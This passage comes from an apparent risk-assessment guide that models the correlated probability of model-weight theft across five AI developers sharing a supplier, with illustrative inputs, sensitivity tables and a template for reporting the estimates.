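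(extra cost of attacking the supplier + gain from one separate target) / gain per client

Suppose a thief values each developer's weights at $100 million, and attacking the supplier costs $150 million more than attacking one developer, including expected retaliation. The threshold is 250/100, or 2.5 clients, so a supplier with three clients is the better target. If security adds another $100 million to the cost of attacking the supplier, the threshold rises to 3.5 and the thief targets individual developers instead.

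The formula fits a thief who wants to steal every model or cause as much damage as possible. A thief who stops after one success gains nothing from the second and third clients, so they give that thief no reason to prefer the supplier.

In a further version of the model by Nagaraj and Lee, the probability of an attack on a supplier is proportional to its number of clients. If that is right, a supplier with one client would have a third of the risk of a supplier with three. Separation would then cut the all-fail probability to 0.011% without its main drawback, since the at-least-one probability would stay almost unchanged, at 30.5%.

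Competition between suppliers might work against this. In a model by Brolley, Cimon and Riordan (2020), competing providers of financial infrastructure charge less than a single provider but also invest less in security. The single provider doesn't invest the ideal amount either, spending too little when the market is small and too much when it is large.

Regulators can sometimes act on the shared supplier directly. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that firms relying on the same few AI models share a dependency that none of them can see or fix alone. Britain created its Critical Third Parties regime to deal with the same problem in cloud services, giving financial regulators powers over important suppliers. This approach resembles the third row of the remedies table, in which everyone keeps the supplier and somebody makes it safer.

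### Which inputs matter most

Nobody has measured any of the inputs, so the assessor needs to know which errors would distort the estimate most. The next table shows the effect of halving and doubling one group of inputs at a time, which also changes the marginals.

| Input | At least one theft, if halved | At least one theft, if doubled | All five, if halved | All five, if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
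| Chance that attackers are strong | 22.3% | 47.0% | 0.098% | 0.39% |
| Shared supplier's risk | 29.7% | 32.2% | 0.10% | 0.38% |
| Separate risks of A, B and C | 26.0% | 38.3% | 0.19% | 0.23% |
| Separate risks of D and E | 24.7% | 40.6% | 0.049% | 0.78% |

The at-least-one probability depends most on the chance of strong attackers and least on the supplier. The all-fail probability depends most on the separate risks of D and E. Both must fail by separate routes, so doubling both risks quadruples the probability. The separate risks of A, B and C hardly affect it, because when all three fail, the supplier is nearly always the reason.

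Experts may misjudge the supplier's risk in either direction. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that an expert may give too much weight to a recent, high-profile failure, and the Mercor breach is an obvious candidate. Nagaraj and Lee see the opposite bias in incident records. Most recorded attackers are criminals who prefer easy targets, so the records contain little evidence about the few attackers who would go after a supplier to reach everyone it supplies.

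A second test keeps the marginals fixed and changes only the assumptions about dependence.

| Assumption, with every marginal unchanged | At least one theft | All five |
|---|---|---|
| As in the worked model | 30.6% | 0.19% |
| Supplier compromises are twice as likely, but each client has an independent 50% chance of escaping | 31.8% | 0.077% |
| Strong attackers who compromise the supplier leave D and E alone | 31.2% | 0.008% |
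| Strong attackers who compromise the supplier always rob D and E too | 28.4% | 3.0% |

The last two rows drop the assumption of conditional independence, first for a thief who wants no more models after stealing one, and then for a thief running a campaign against all five developers. The probability that at least one developer fails barely changes between these two cases, but the probability that all five fail changes by a factor of nearly 370, far more than it does when any input is halved or doubled.

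An assessor with time to ask the experts one more question should therefore ask how likely it is that strong attackers who had compromised the supplier would also rob both D and E in the same year. In the model, this probability is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%, which rests only on the assumption of independence. If the experts said 30%, the all-fail probability would be about 0.9%.

### How to report the estimate

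If a report gave only "30.6%" and "0.19%", readers could not tell whether 0.19% came from evidence about D and E or from a convenient assumption, and the decimal places would make the estimates look far more precise than their inputs are. Murray and colleagues' study of AI-assisted attacks sets a useful precedent by reporting how much each risk factor contributes to the uncertainty in the total.

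Segoviano and Goodhart offer a template for reporting the results. They report the probability that every bank is in distress, the expected number in distress given that at least one is, a table of conditional probabilities for every pair, and the chance that at least one other bank becomes distressed given that a particular bank has. In the worked model, the expected number of thefts given at least one is 1.6, compared with 1.2 if thefts were independent. The chance that at least one other developer loses its weights is 69% given a theft at B and 45% given a theft at D.

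The whole estimate fits in a short table.

| Item | Entry for the worked example |
|---|---|
| Target event | An unauthorised copy of a developer's model weights leaves its control, by theft or leak, whether or not anyone notices |
| Period | One year, with the start date |
| Source of the inputs | Invented for illustration |
| Marginals, covering every route | 9.1% each for A, B and C; 10.3% each for D and E |
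| Dependence assumptions | A, B and C share one supplier; attackers' strength affects every route; routes are independent once that strength is known; no theft spreads to another developer or warns it |
| At-least-one probability | About 31%; 22% to 47% when one input is halved or doubled |
| All-fail probability | About 0.2%; 0.008% to 3% under other dependence assumptions |
| Bounds under any dependence, with these marginals | At least one: 10.3% to 48.0%. All five: 0% to 9.1% |
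| Most influential assumptions | At least one: the chance of strong attackers. All five: whether thieves who compromise the supplier also rob D and E |
| Updates | A theft at D raises A's probability to 18%; a theft at B raises it to 47% |

The bounds row needs its qualification because the 48.0% limit does not apply to the 47% in the at-least-one probability row. That 47% comes from doubling the chance of strong attackers, which also raises the marginals. The report should also attach the three rows of inputs so that a reader who puts the chance of strong attackers at 50% instead of 30% can redo the calculation and get 42%.
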